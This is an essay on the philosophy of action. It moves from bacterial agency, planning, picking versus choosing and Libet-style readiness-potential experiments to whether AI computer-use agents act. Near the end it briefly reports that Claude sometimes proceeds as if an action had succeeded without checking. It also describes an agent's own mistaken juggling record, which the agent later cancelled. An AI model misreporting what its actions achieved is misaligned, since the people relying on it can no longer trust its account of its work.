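**Interactional asymmetry.** An agent must be an active source of what goes on between it and its surroundings. Barandiaran and colleagues first consider measuring this by energy, but a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work and still seems to be acting. Statistics don't settle the matter either, because a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it move in almost the same way after the first instant. They therefore define the asymmetry as follows:

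- dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)
- dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)
- Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of its surroundings, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The top two equations are symmetric, since the agent and its surroundings each change in a way that depends on both. The bottom equation adds an asymmetry, because during some period T the agent's own state changes one of the conditions, p. For example, a diver's muscles end the diver's contact with the rock, and gravity then causes the fall. A bacterium changes the sugar it will meet by swimming in a different direction. But the bacterium isn't changing the conditions in this way when water merely seeps through its membrane.

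**Normativity.** An agent must regulate these changes by a standard of its own, which it can meet or fail to meet. The law of gravity isn't such a standard for a planet, because the planet can't fail to obey it. A bacterium that keeps failing to find sugar can no longer rebuild itself and falls apart, so finding sugar is good for the bacterium itself, whatever an observer might want. A tremor caused by Parkinson's disease starts within the person but isn't regulated by any such standard. Having a standard that a change meets isn't enough to make something the agent of that change. When a cat warms her kitten, the warming meets one of the kitten's needs, but the cat is the one acting.

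In a table that asks whether "the system" is an agent, Barandiaran and colleagues answer no for the tremor. That answer makes sense only if it is about the tremor and not the person. Read this way, their conditions can be used to test particular movements. A bacterium's swimming passes easily, but the idle movement of the reader's tongue may not, because it is hard to name any standard that the movement could fail to meet, so an act that nobody intends is not necessarily a simpler version of what a bacterium does.

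Bacteria may also need a category of their own. Fulda argues that they are too adaptable to be mere machines but lack the open-ended responsiveness to reasons that thinking agents have. On this view, philosophers who assume that agency requires thought are left with two bad options, treating bacteria as automata or crediting them with minds.

Tyler Burge's account of "primitive agency" also includes single cells, such as amoebae and paramecia. As Pollon explains, Burge counts eating, swimming and mating as acts, but not shivering, sneezing or the freezing of a deer in headlights. For Burge, an act is behaviour by the whole organism that is normally useful to it and comes from its "central behavioral capacities", not purely from subsystems.

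A bacterium's swimming fits the early parts of this description well, since the whole cell moves and moving gets it to food. Its central capacities are much harder to identify. In a person one might look to the brain, but a bacterium has no nervous system or, unlike an amoeba, even a nucleus. A chemical signal passes from its sensors to the motors that make it swim, and Burge's account gives no clear way to tell whether this is central coordination or something more like a reflex.

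Pollon thinks this is a fatal problem for Burge because, without a biological account of what "central" means, any behaviour could turn out to be an act, and no discovery could show that Burge was wrong. The objection seems too harsh for primates, since Buehler's work suggests what a central capacity might be in them, but it is fair for single cells.

Pollon's own proposal is easier to test. Tiny algae and water fleas move to the best overall place they can find, balancing competing needs, and Pollon takes this to be the basic form of agency. The proposal fits the bacterium, but Ruth's click is harder to fit because she hardly goes anywhere.

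### Too much or too little

| Event | Starts within the creature? | Intentional under some description? | Guided by the creature? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A heart beats | Yes | No | No |
| A reader's tongue moves unnoticed | Yes | Probably not | Unclear |
| Someone brushes their teeth by mistake | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
| A spider walks | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
| A bacterium swims towards sugar | Yes | No | Only if its sensors and motors count as "it" |
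| Ruth clicks "Buy" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Initiation is too broad a criterion, because a heartbeat meets it as easily as Ruth's click does. Intention may be too narrow, since it casts doubt on whether the tooth-brushing, and perhaps anything a spider does, counts as an act. How much this narrowness matters depends on what the criterion is for. Excluding spiders and idle tongues is acceptable if the aim is to determine when it makes sense to ask a person for reasons, but not if the aim is to separate everything that creatures do from everything that happens to them.

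Guidance gives more believable answers about the spider and the tooth-brushing, but only if we can already tell a creature's own corrections from those its parts make. Psychology offers some help with that for people and macaques, but it is not clear that the difference exists in a bacterium.

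## Non-triviality: when an act is more than a twitch done on purpose

An act of any size can meet the conditions of initiation, intention and guidance. A patient who moves a toe a millimetre at a surgeon's request meets all three, and so does an officer who launches a missile. Many people will still feel that the officer's act shows agency in a way that the patient's does not. The non-triviality criterion expresses this feeling as the claim that only acts above some level show agency in the full sense.

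No established theory goes by that name. Philosophers have described several things that might lift an act above a twitch done on purpose, mostly without claiming that an act which lacks them is no act at all. An act could be non-trivial in any of these senses:

- Its consequences matter.
- It belongs to a plan that extends over time.
- The person chooses it for reasons and doesn't pick it arbitrarily.
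- The person stands behind the motive that leads to it.

These can occur separately, as four examples show. An officer presses a button that launches a missile. Someone goes for an idle stroll. A shopper takes one of several identical tins of soup from a shelf. An addict who hates being addicted buys another dose.

### Consequences that matter

An act is non-trivial in this sense if it makes a difference that somebody has reason to care about. The launch qualifies, and so does the addict's purchase, which may ruin the addict's health. The stroll and the soup normally don't.

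However, consequences depend on luck. Suppose one of the soup tins is contaminated, and the shopper happens to take it. Her act has grave consequences, but she was no more in charge of what she did than if she had taken the tin beside it. Or suppose a wire has come loose behind the officer's button, so pressing it does nothing. The officer made the same decision and movement as if the button had worked, and it would be odd if a loose wire had reduced the officer's agency.

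We could count the consequences the person expects instead of the actual ones. That gives a better answer about the loose wire, but it makes the act non-trivial because of the officer's thinking, which we can describe more directly in terms of plans and reasons.

### Acts that belong to a plan

Michael Bratman's work on planning explains why people need to settle things in advance. They can't work everything out when they act, and they have to coordinate with other people and with their own later actions.

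Suppose Ruth decides on Monday to cook for friends on Saturday. Her plan is partial, since she hasn't decided what to cook. But it already gives her problems to solve, such as when to go shopping, and it rules out a concert on Saturday evening. She also won't reconsider the plan every morning unless something changes. A desire to see her friends would not do any of this by itself.

Buying soup for Saturday's dinner is non-trivial in this sense, although nothing in Ruth's plan favours one tin over another. The idle stroll is trivial. The missile launch probably belongs to a plan involving many people. The addict may also have planned carefully, hiding money and inventing an excuse to leave the house, so planning isn't what the addict's purchase lacks, if it lacks anything.

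Plans can make very small acts look important. *Free will and neurosurgical resections of the supplementary motor area* gives the example of a doctor who is stopped in a corridor on the way to a morning meeting and asked when they decided to put their left foot in front of their right. The doctor might reasonably answer that they decided when they got up and didn't call in sick, or even when they chose to train as a neurosurgeon. If a footstep can count as carrying out a career plan in this way, few footsteps are trivial.

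The planning test is also too strict. Someone who jumps into a river to save a drowning child had no plan to do so a few seconds earlier, but the rescue is not trivial.

### Picking and choosing

In a 1977 paper called "Picking and Choosing", the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser separated two ways of settling on something. People choose when they decide on the basis of reasons, as Ullmann-Margalit explains, and they pick when they are strictly indifferent between the alternatives. Her example is a row of Campbell's soup cans in a supermarket. Being torn between two jobs is different, because each job has attractions that the other lacks. (The paper reached well beyond philosophy. Sunstein, in *Picking vs. Choosing*, credits its argument with shaping an entire career.)

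People usually pick while carrying out a choice. The shopper has a reason to take a tin of soup but no reason to take this tin instead of the next one, so she chooses to buy soup and picks the tin. An officer with two identical launch buttons would choose to launch the missile and pick a button. The stroller may have chosen to go out for air and then picked every turn. The addict has a reason to buy the drug, because it will end the craving.

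Agents need to be able to pick, so picking is not a failure of agency. A shopper who couldn't pick would be stuck at the shelf, like the donkey in the old puzzle that starves between two equal piles of hay. Ullmann-Margalit thinks picking is everywhere in human life, and that commercial societies would be much harder to navigate if people tried to choose every time.

Ullmann-Margalit, in *Opting*, argues that standard decision theory applies mainly to medium-sized decisions, and that very small decisions and very big ones that transform the person who makes them need separate treatment. If that is right, ranking acts by how well they fit the usual model of weighing reasons may put some of the most important decisions in a life below medium-sized ones, such as choosing a washing machine.

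### Flicking a wrist in the laboratory

Neuroscientists who study voluntary action have mostly studied picking. *Action fluency and conscious intention* describes the difficulty of keeping tight control over an experiment while letting participants act of their own accord. Arbitrary movements are a convenient compromise.

In the best-known experiment, which Benjamin Libet and colleagues published in 1983, participants flexed a wrist or finger whenever they felt the urge. They watched a dot moving round a clock face and reported where it had been when they first became aware of the urge. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of negative voltage that researchers can see by averaging over many movements. According to *Prevalence of a Late Readiness Potential During a Deliberate Decision-Making Task* (Blignaut and van den Heever, 2022), the build-up started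 about 550 milliseconds before the movement, and the reported urge came about 200 milliseconds before it. Libet inferred that the brain starts to produce an act before the person consciously decides on it.

The movements in this experiment are about as trivial as acts can be. In *Free Wally*, Verbaarschot, Farquhar and Haselager remark that a participant who had to explain one of them could only shrug or say "I just wanted to". But each movement was part of a plan, because the participants had agreed to take part. As *The performance of mind* points out, they had already consciously decided to make the movement, and only its exact timing remained open.

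In 2012, Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene proposed that the early build-up does not reflect a decision at all. In their model, activity in the brain drifts up and down at random, and the person moves when it happens to cross a threshold. Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, use the same equation for how the activity, x, changes over a very short time, Δt:

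- change in x = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

I is a steady push towards moving, which comes from knowing that the task requires a movement sooner or later. The leak, k, pulls the activity back down, more strongly the higher it gets. The noise, ξ, is random, and c sets its strength. The exact moment when the person moves depends largely on this noise.

On this model, the build-up results from how researchers calculate it. They line up their recordings at the moment of movement and average the activity that came before. Activity in the model changes gradually, so if it has just crossed the threshold, it was probably quite high a moment earlier. The average therefore slopes towards the threshold, even though nothing was decided when the slope began. Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, adds that noise in the brain is itself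 correlated over time, and explores how this affects the model. According to *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement*, this account places the decision to move only about 150 milliseconds before the action.

*Free Will and Neuroscience* describes a second experiment that tested the model. Participants pressed a button whenever they liked, but sometimes a sound told them to press it at once. If the model is right, people should respond fastest when their activity happens to be near the threshold. A slow negative drift should then precede the fast responses and begin well before the sound, when participants could not have known it was coming. The researchers found this drift.

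Other evidence is less favourable. If the brain's activity is always drifting, build-ups should sometimes occur without a movement. Discover's *The Ghost of Libet Returns* reports that a team including Schurger searched for build-ups and found convincing ones only immediately before movements. *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements* calls the evidence that random fluctuations play this role "only indirect".

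That doesn't make Libet's interpretation right. In *Probing for intentions*, Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) interrupted people and asked whether they were aware of preparing to move. The build-up of brain activity before the interruption was unrelated to their answers, which is hard to explain if the build-up marks the start of a conscious intention.

### A button press worth a thousand dollars

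If random fluctuations determine an act only when the person has no reason to prefer one option, the readiness potential should shrink when the person has such a reason. Maoz and colleagues tested this by varying whether identical button presses were trivial or important.

Participants first rated 50 charities from 1 to 7 by how much they wanted to support them. In each of the 360 trials that followed, they saw two charities on a screen and pressed a key with the left or right index finger. In deliberate blocks, the charity they chose could receive $1,000, while in arbitrary blocks both charities could receive $500, whichever key they pressed. The donations were real, but lotteries determined which trials led to one. The researchers analysed data from 18 of the 20 participants.

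The participants took 2.33 seconds on average to make a deliberate choice and 0.99 seconds to make an arbitrary one. Their deliberate choices matched their earlier ratings 91 per cent of the time, while their arbitrary choices did so 52 per cent of the time, which is close to chance.

A clear readiness potential came before the arbitrary presses, but it was absent, or at least much weaker, before the deliberate ones. Fourteen of the 18 participants showed a significant downward slope in voltage before arbitrary presses, and only five did before deliberate ones. The difference remained when the researchers compared each person's faster deliberate choices with their slower arbitrary ones, so the extra thinking time probably doesn't explain it. The researchers could not tell from some of their tests whether the potential had disappeared or only shrunk. A later signal, more closely tied to preparing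 to move a particular hand, was the same in both conditions.

Other studies have not found this difference. Verbaarschot and colleagues had one group play a computer game in which they tried to free a captive whale by washing away the hunters guarding it, while another group made pointless moves in a similar-looking game. The readiness potential did not differ between the groups.

Blignaut and van den Heever asked people to convict or acquit criminals after reading about pairs of crimes. In deliberate blocks, participants believed that the cases were unsolved and that their answers would count towards selecting a jury. In arbitrary blocks, they believed that the cases were closed and that nobody would evaluate their answers. Readiness potentials appeared before both deliberate and arbitrary verdicts in the 24 people whose data they analysed. However, the researchers had filtered out slow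 changes in voltage, so the study provides little evidence about the early build-up of these potentials. It is also doubtful that the arbitrary verdicts were arbitrary, because someone deciding between a thief and a murderer has a reason to prefer one answer even if nobody will check it.

The most informative follow-up is *A multi-measurement study of the relation between deliberation and volition* (Pech, Caspar and colleagues, 2025), which Maoz co-authored. In the study, 50 people squeezed one of two handgrips to choose between packages of virtual paint. The paint filled buckets that were worth money in some blocks and nothing in others. The readiness potential was stronger before the rewarded choices, the opposite of what Maoz and colleagues had found.

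This evidence is modest. Pech and colleagues compared the size and slope of the potential in unrewarded choices with those in easy and hard rewarded ones. Two of the four comparisons only just reached the usual standard for evidence of a difference, and the other two were inconclusive. The task also differed, because participants had to wait at least a second before squeezing and were earning money for themselves, not for a charity.

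Participants also rated the rewarded choices as slightly more willed, at about 75 points out of 100 against 70, and squeezed the grip a little harder. But the difficult rewarded choices, which took longer, didn't feel more willed than the easy ones or make participants squeeze harder. Having something to gain seems to have mattered more than how much they deliberated.

Pech and colleagues also note that the earlier studies finding no difference used statistics that could not show the two conditions were the same. One of those studies compared a 192-metre bungee jump with a one-metre jump, but in only two people.

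So we can't assume that what happens in the brain before a trivial act also happens before an important one. It's still unclear whether the readiness potential gets weaker, gets stronger or stays the same when more is at stake. But none of this suggests that the trivial presses weren't actions, since the participants made them on purpose, because the experimenter had asked them to, and could have held them back. A difference in the readiness potential would show that people can arrive at an action in more than one way. Small movements are therefore better for studying what makes something an action than for studying how people decide what matters to them.

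### Standing behind a motive

The addict's purchase has serious consequences, may follow a careful plan and is done for a reason. Yet the addict might say afterwards, "That wasn't really me." Harry Frankfurt's 1971 theory offers one explanation. People have desires about their own desires, which Frankfurt calls "second-order". The reluctant addict wants the drug but also wants not to be moved by that desire, and so buys it out of a desire they don't identify with. A contented addict could make the same purchase in the same way and identify completely with the desire behind it.

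Frankfurt used this idea to distinguish persons from other agents, not agents from things that cannot act. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is still only a desire, so it is unclear why it should represent what the person really wants. The addict might come to see the wish to be sober as a strict parent's, and disown that wish instead of the craving.

David Velleman took the problem further in 1992, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Velleman's argument against the standard causal theory of action goes roughly like this:

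1. A person can disown any of the desires and beliefs that cause an action.
2. When that happens, the desires and beliefs produce the movement without the person's taking part.
3. So having such states cause a movement isn't enough for the person to take part in it.
4. What is needed is a state that plays the part of the person, and which the person cannot disown.

Velleman proposes that this state is the desire to act in accordance with reasons. The proposal has some appeal, because someone who wonders whether to go along with that desire is already looking for a reason. Velleman thinks that without such a state, the standard theory describes at best a defective sort of action, not "human action par excellence".

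Bratman agrees that the standard theory leaves out self-government but thinks we can explain it without appealing to a desire that nobody could disown. He appeals instead to "self-governing policies", plans about which desires to treat as reasons. The addict might have a policy of giving the craving no weight when deciding how to spend money. Although the addict can still reconsider this policy, it has a better claim than a passing wish to represent the addict's own standpoint, because it helps unify the addict's life over time.

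This test is hard to apply to ordinary acts. A person out for a stroll probably has no view about the desire to stroll. If standing behind a motive requires having reflected on it, then almost everything people do is trivial, including much of what they do at work. But if not objecting to the motive is enough, then even a spider's walking passes the test.

The test also gives a strange result if the officer launches the missile out of fear of a superior and despises that fear. It counts the launch as trivial because the officer doesn't endorse the motive.

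| Act | Do the consequences matter? | Part of a longer plan? | Chosen for reasons? | Does the person stand behind the motive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launching a missile | Yes | Usually | Usually | Not if the officer despises the motive |
| Strolling idly | Usually not | No | Going out, perhaps, but not each turning | They probably have no view |
| Taking one of several identical soup tins | Usually not | Buying soup may be, but taking this tin isn't | Buying soup is, but taking this tin isn't | They have nothing to object to |
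| Buying a drug as a reluctant addict | Yes | Often | Yes, to end the craving | No |

### Mele's reply

Alfred Mele thinks Velleman is looking for something that doesn't exist. A desire can't be the agent, because agents deliberate, decide and act, and desires do none of these things. Saying that a desire plays the part of the agent can only be a metaphor.

Mele also rejects the inference that someone who disowns a motive takes no part in acting on it. The reluctant addict finds the seller, counts out the money and watches for the police, so it is more natural to say that the addict takes part in a defective way. Davidson's climber, by contrast, takes no part when a thought unnerves him and his grip loosens. If we treat the two cases alike, we lose the difference between doing something we wish we weren't doing and not doing anything.

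Velleman's own wording strengthens this reply, since a defective action is still an action. The standard theory is meant to explain what it is to act intentionally, and Mele sees no reason to reject it for not also explaining what it is to act freely or wholeheartedly. Velleman could still be right that acting in these ways requires something more, but his proposal would then add to the standard theory rather than replace it.

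In *Intentional agency*, O'Brien (2019) gives another reason to keep the basic category broad. When philosophers ask what makes an agent free or morally responsible, they assume that some agents act intentionally without being fully free or fully responsible. Examples include children, some animals, and adults under duress.

O'Brien compares a cat with a child. The cat stops stalking a pigeon when a dog appears, because the dog frightens it. The child stops reaching for an apple after realising that it belongs to a friend and that taking it would be wrong. The cat, as O'Brien describes it, can't compare options or treat the dog as a reason to retreat. O'Brien suggests using these abilities to distinguish kinds of intentional agent, instead of concluding that the cat isn't one.

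### A threshold or a scale?

Another difficulty for a threshold for action is that how trivial an act is can depend on how we describe it. Whether the officer acted can't depend on whether we say "pressing a button" or "launching a missile". An act's consequences don't change with the description, but of all its features they depend most on luck.

A defender of the threshold could say we should always use the most ambitious description under which the act is intentional, but then hardly any acts would be trivial. The officer's act would be launching a missile, and the shopper's would be getting dinner ready for her friends. Even the patient who moves a toe a millimetre would be helping a surgeon check whether an operation has worked.

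Non-triviality works better as a way of grading what we already count as acts, although the table shows that it isn't a single scale. The addict's purchase scores higher than the stroll for planning but lower for standing behind the motive, and there is no obvious way to combine the scores. If someone calls one act "more agential" than another, we need to ask in which respect. The seriousness of the consequences matters when we decide how carefully to investigate who did something, but whether the person stood behind the motive matters more when we decide how far the act reflects on them.

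There may still be a threshold for certain kinds of *agent*. O'Brien points out that people sometimes behave rigidly and compulsively, so it is more plausible to require that agents be capable of flexible behaviour than that they always show it. We could treat planning and choosing for reasons the same way. Anscombe similarly thought that people can act for no particular reason only because they do other things for reasons. On this view, someone who spends an afternoon strolling and picking soup tins is no less a planner, but a creature that could only pick would be a different kind of agent.

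## What an AI agent does when it clicks a button

Suppose Ruth asks an AI agent to order the novel instead of clicking "Buy" herself. A few seconds later, the pointer on her screen moves to "Buy" and the shop's computer records an order, although nobody has moved a finger. To decide whether anything apart from Ruth has acted, we need to know what happened between her request and the click, and what started it.

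### Agents and thermostats

The software is an agent under a definition used in computer science. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, defines an agent as anything we can view as perceiving its surroundings through sensors and acting on them through actuators (parts that produce effects, such as motors). A thermostat qualifies because it senses a room's temperature and acts on the room by switching the heating on or off.

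This definition lets engineers describe a chess program and a self-driving car in the same terms. But like bare initiation, it is too broad to distinguish Ruth from a light switch. As van Lier and Muñoz-Gil point out in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024), an electric door and a person both interact with their surroundings, but only the person seems to have real control over how they do so.

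Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, tried to narrow the definition. For them, an autonomous agent is a system that senses and acts on its surroundings over time, in pursuit of its own agenda, and in a way that affects what it senses later. A program that prints payslips and then stops doesn't qualify, because the payslips don't affect what it reads next. A thermostat still seems to qualify, since the heating changes the temperature it later measures. We could exclude the thermostat by saying that its agenda is really the householder's, but then we would have to explain what makes an agenda a system's own, which is about as hard as explaining what makes a movement a person's own.

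### From screenshot to click

Anthropic's *Computer use tool* explains how developers can let the company's Claude models operate a computer. The developer writes an application that sits between the model and the computer, and a click then comes about in four steps:

1. The application sends the model the user's request, a list of available commands and, when the model asks for one, a screenshot.
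2. The model, a large neural network, produces text. Some of the text may be a remark to the user, such as "I'll open the web browser". The rest is a command in a fixed format, which gives the name "left_click" and a position on the screenshot, such as 512 pixels across and 742 down.
3. The application reads the command, moves the pointer to that position and clicks.
4. The application adds the result to its record of the conversation, often with a new screenshot, and sends the whole record back to the model.

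The cycle repeats until the model produces a response with no command, or the application reaches a limit the developer has set.

The model has no direct connection to the mouse, so it sends commands to an application that carries them out. If the application shrinks a screenshot before sending it to the model, it must scale the model's coordinates back up, or the click will land in the wrong place. The model can put several commands in one response, for example to click on a search box, type some words and take a screenshot. The application runs them in order and stops if one fails. Developers can also have the application ask a person to approve a command before running it.

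### Which step is the basic act?

We can ask "By doing what?" about this click as we did about Ruth's. The agent orders the novel by clicking "Buy", clicks by giving a command, and gives the command by producing text. The text counts as a command only because the application's rules treat it as one, much as a raised hand counts as a question at a lecture. The model produces the text through a great many calculations. Like the nerve signals in Ruth's arm, these are how the act happens, not a separate act that comes first.

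If the agent is the model, the basic act is producing text, and the click is one of its effects. If the application crashes before the pointer moves, the model has still produced the text, just as a paralysed patient may still have tried to move an arm.

If the agent is the whole program, including the model, the application and the tools, then the model's text is only a signal passing from one part of the agent to another, and the basic act is the click. *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) uses "agent" to mean the complete deployed system.

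The model also presents a character, with a name and a way of speaking. The "I" in "I'll open the web browser" appears to refer to this character. In the character's story, it clicks the button directly. But it is doubtful whether a character can do anything. When Sherlock Holmes lights his pipe in the stories, no tobacco burns. Ruth's money really does leave her account, but the program causes this, whatever the character is like.

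| Candidate agent | Basic act | What plays the part of a body? |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Producing text | The hardware that runs it, if anything |
| The whole program | Clicking | The pointer and keyboard controls |
| The character | Clicking, in the story the text tells | Whatever body the text gives it |

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) describes the tools that developers connect to language models as defining the models' "bodies". The quotation marks seem right, because a developer can replace the mouse with a search engine between requests. The developer also helps determine which actions are basic. Anthropic offers separate commands for pressing and releasing the mouse button, and a single command for the whole click. If the developer withholds the single command, the agent clicks by doing two other things, pressing the button and releasing it.

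It is also hard to say where the agent ends. Barandiaran and Almendros find it difficult to identify "the system" even in a simple chatbot. It could be the text that the model is processing, the network of operations that transforms the text, or the hardware that runs those operations. With a computer-use agent, a person may be involved as well. If Ruth has to approve the click, her own intentional act comes between the text and the order, and we can no longer use the accordion effect to say clearly whose act the order was.

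### What sets the agent going

Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, observes that most current AI agents start working in response to something external, typically a user's request, an event, a command, a schedule or a tool's result. They may then carry out a long series of steps. Ferreira calls this pattern "reactive". A "proactive" agent would weigh what it observes against its standing commitments and decide whether to act at all. For example, a personal assistant might detect an alert from its user's workplace, a burst of messages about a school event and a sign that the user hasn't moved for hours. It would have to decide, without being asked, which of these to mention and when.

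At least four things could lead Ruth's agent to click something. She might ask it for a novel. A timer might run the agent every Friday to look for new books. An email might arrive with news that a book is back in stock. Or the agent might find halfway through an order that it has to log in, and set itself that sub-goal.

| What sets off the click | Does it start in the model? | Does it start in the whole program? | Does it start with the character? |
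|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's prompt | No | No | No, the character is responding to her |
| A timer | No | Yes, if the timer is part of the program | No, the timer is like an alarm clock |
| An email | No | No | No |
| A sub-goal | Partly, because the model wrote the sub-goal but the application has to call the model again | Yes | Yes, in the story the text tells |

These answers use a strict reading of "start", on which a thing starts a change only if nothing outside it triggered the change. A model then starts almost nothing, since it doesn't compute anything until another program calls it. The whole program starts more, but when a timer sets it off, it starts things only in the way that an alarm clock does. On a looser reading, a thing starts a change if it responds to a trigger with a change of its own. The model and the program would then pass in every row, but this reading would also let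 a light switch pass.

An outside trigger doesn't rule out agency, since the driver who brakes at a red light is still an agent. Ferreira similarly accepts that a system that acts only when told can be an agent.

Philosophical accounts of initiation require more. If starting something means having the right mental states cause it, the sub-goal counts only if it amounts to an intention or a desire. If the cause must be the agent itself or an uncaused act of will, it is hard to see how the program's records could show whether there was such a cause.

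Thomas Reid's test, whether the agent could have held back, is easier to apply. A model can always produce a response with no command in it, which is how the cycle normally ends. But developers often make a model's output partly random, so the same screenshot might lead to a click on one occasion and not on another. That difference depends on chance, so it isn't a power to hold back.

### What agents do without a task

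When Ruth asks for a novel, she supplies both the goal and the trigger. Several researchers have tried removing the user's goal. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes a system in which users can still send prompts and feedback, but the agent sets its own task. This is weaker evidence of self-direction than it sounds, because the designers made setting a task a stage in the agent's loop.

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) told six models that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. Each model had three runs of ten cycles, and its final response in each cycle became a note to itself for the next. The model could also store memories and send messages to a human operator. In seven of the 18 runs the agent took on a project. One agent designed a variation on a search method inspired by ants and wrote a program to test it, but it had no means of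 running the program. In four runs the agent experimented on itself, and in the other seven it philosophised about its own nature.

The pattern depended heavily on the model. All six runs with OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, while all three with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. So what the agents did came largely from how their makers had trained the models. The instructions also influenced them, because they described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore.

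Cloos and colleagues put 13 copies of an agent called Eko, running on Claude Opus 4.7, on separate copies of a simulated island for 30 hours each. Eko had a virtual body that could walk, jump, and carry, place and throw things, and the island contained twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Every hour the program restored the island and cleared the current conversation, but Eko kept its notes. Nobody gave it a task. One copy spelled its name in cubes, went bowling with the rock, and threw the ring into the sea, then built a stone heart in memory of the ring.

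The agents also learned. Cloos and colleagues later asked them to build as many towers of five blocks as they could in an hour. Eight of the 13 built more than two, compared with two of 13 agents new to the island. Building more than two requires extra blocks, which a player can make by throwing the rock hard enough. When the researchers erased every mention of this technique from one agent's notes, its average fell from six towers to two.

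These agents still received outside direction. A program sent the word "Begin" at the start of each session and prompted the model to continue whenever it stopped. A file also described Eko as curious, easily bored and interested in exploring.

Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, found much less activity. They gave ten models access to folders of records from invented public services, such as a hospital planning its staffing. Most of the 2,400 runs used one of three open-ended prompts, such as "Do what you want." In 80 per cent of those runs, the agent wrote no file and carried on until it ran out of turns or time. It usually spent its turns reading, often rereading the same files. About 19 per cent produced a document or a task of the agent's own choosing, compared with 86 per cent of runs in which the prompt asked for a summary.

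The folders changed only when the agent changed them, so a document written on turn 30 can't be a response to something that arrived on turn 29. In a real office, colleagues reply and new files appear, so an observer can't tell whether an agent is directing itself or reacting to events.

The low rate of activity doesn't show that AI agents in general are passive. Most of the models were small or, by late 2026, old, and each run lasted at most 50 turns. In about a third of the open-ended runs, the agent stated that it needed an instruction, but it had no way to ask for one, so Kozachek and Srivastava had to count this as inaction.

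In the studies by Szeider, by Cloos and colleagues, and by Kozachek and Srivastava, another program kept calling the model, so none of them shows a model starting up by itself. They do show that what an agent does can come from the model and its notes even when the prompt to do *something* comes from outside. Benjamin Libet's participants were also told to act, although he left only the timing to them.

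Eko's pauses may be better evidence of initiation than its games. After arranging cubes into a spiral galaxy, one agent wrote that it was resting on the galaxy's edge. It then answered each of several automatic prompts to continue with a single full stop. The prompts made the model produce text each time, but they didn't make the agent move its body. This looks like Reid's power not to act, although a model can also produce a row of full stops because it has fallen into a repetitive pattern.

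### Words the model did not produce

The application sends the model a record that includes the model's earlier words. Labels in the record show whose turn each piece of text belongs to, and Anthropic's sample code labels the model's responses "assistant". But the developer controls the application and can usually insert text the model never produced into the model's turn.

Suppose a developer clicks "Buy" on a novel by hand, then adds a line to the record in which the model gives the command to click. The model has no more acted than a patient does when a physiotherapist lifts his arm, but anyone reading the record would think that the model had ordered the novel.

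The comparison is less exact after the intervention, because the patient can usually carry on as if nobody had lifted the arm, while inserted words affect what the model produces next. Inserting words is more like a teacher guiding a child's hand through the first letter of a word and then letting go. The teacher wrote the first letter and the child wrote the rest, even if the child would otherwise have written a different word.

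If the agent is the character, inserted words may be as much the agent's own as any others. When a new author takes over a series of novels, the detective's lines still belong to the detective. But then words can belong to a character even when neither the character nor the model behind it started them, which is a reason to doubt that characters initiate anything.

Szeider came across a related puzzle. After ten cycles, Szeider replaced the model with a different one and asked it to rate its own experience from 1, for none at all, to 10, for experience like a human's. The new model was now judging a record that another model had produced. Grok 4 gave an average of 1 when the record was its own and 9.3 when the record came from Claude Sonnet 4. Its answers about "itself" depended on what was in the record, not on which model had written it. (Researchers have also tested whether models disown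 words that somebody has inserted, but that has more to do with intention than with initiation.)

### One set of conditions, two verdicts

An AI agent might seem to meet the three conditions for minimal agency (being a distinct individual, an active source of what it does, and guided by a standard of its own) as easily as a bacterium does. Barandiaran and Almendros apply the conditions to ChatGPT and conclude that language models are not autonomous agents:

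- A bacterium keeps rebuilding itself, but people have to maintain a language model and its hardware.
- The standards a model works to come from its developers, who choose the measure of error that they use in training. Nothing is at stake for the model if it fails, and it doesn't notice its mistakes unless someone prompts it to look.
- A prompt pushes the model towards its next output. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the difference between reaching for a bicycle and having the wind push you towards it.

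They make a partial exception for models that work in a loop, because such a model can affect what it later responds to and so is partly the source of what it does.

The behaviour of one agent, Eko, casts doubt on the claim about mistakes. Eko checked its record of 50 juggling catches, realised that the cube had never left its hands, cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. Automatic prompts kept it going, but none told it to check. Other agents are less careful, and Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes carries on as if an action had worked, without checking the result. But even a careful agent may have nothing at stake. The island returned to its original state every hour, however well Eko had done.

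In *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, Longin (2020) thinks that AI systems meet all three conditions because their hardware or software distinguishes them from their surroundings, they use up computing resources when they interact with the world, and their designers give them goals. Longin's versions of the conditions are much weaker than what Barandiaran et al. had in mind, and a digital thermostat could meet them. Barandiaran et al. had rejected energy as a test and wanted standards that come from the system itself.

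Longin also thinks that a theory on which every AI system is an agent is too loose. Theories that require beliefs, desires and intentions are too strict, because in Longin's view no AI system has these states in the required sense. Neither kind of theory distinguishes a robot vacuum cleaner from something more capable. Longin therefore proposes a scale with levels in between. One level comes from a "minimal theory of mind" developed by Stephen Butterfill and Ian Apperly, which psychologists use to explain how young children and other primates keep track of what others believe. To reach this level, a system must link the movements it observes to goals. It must also register where it has come across an object and act as if the object were still there.

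A computer-use agent seems to meet part of this standard. It registers the position of the "Buy" button from a screenshot. If it gives several commands at once, it will click there even if an advert has since pushed the button down the page. But clicking in the right place doesn't show that an agent can tell what somebody else's movements are for. Researchers could test for that ability separately, which is an advantage of Longin's approach over a simple yes-or-no answer.

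### Does an agent have to be alive?

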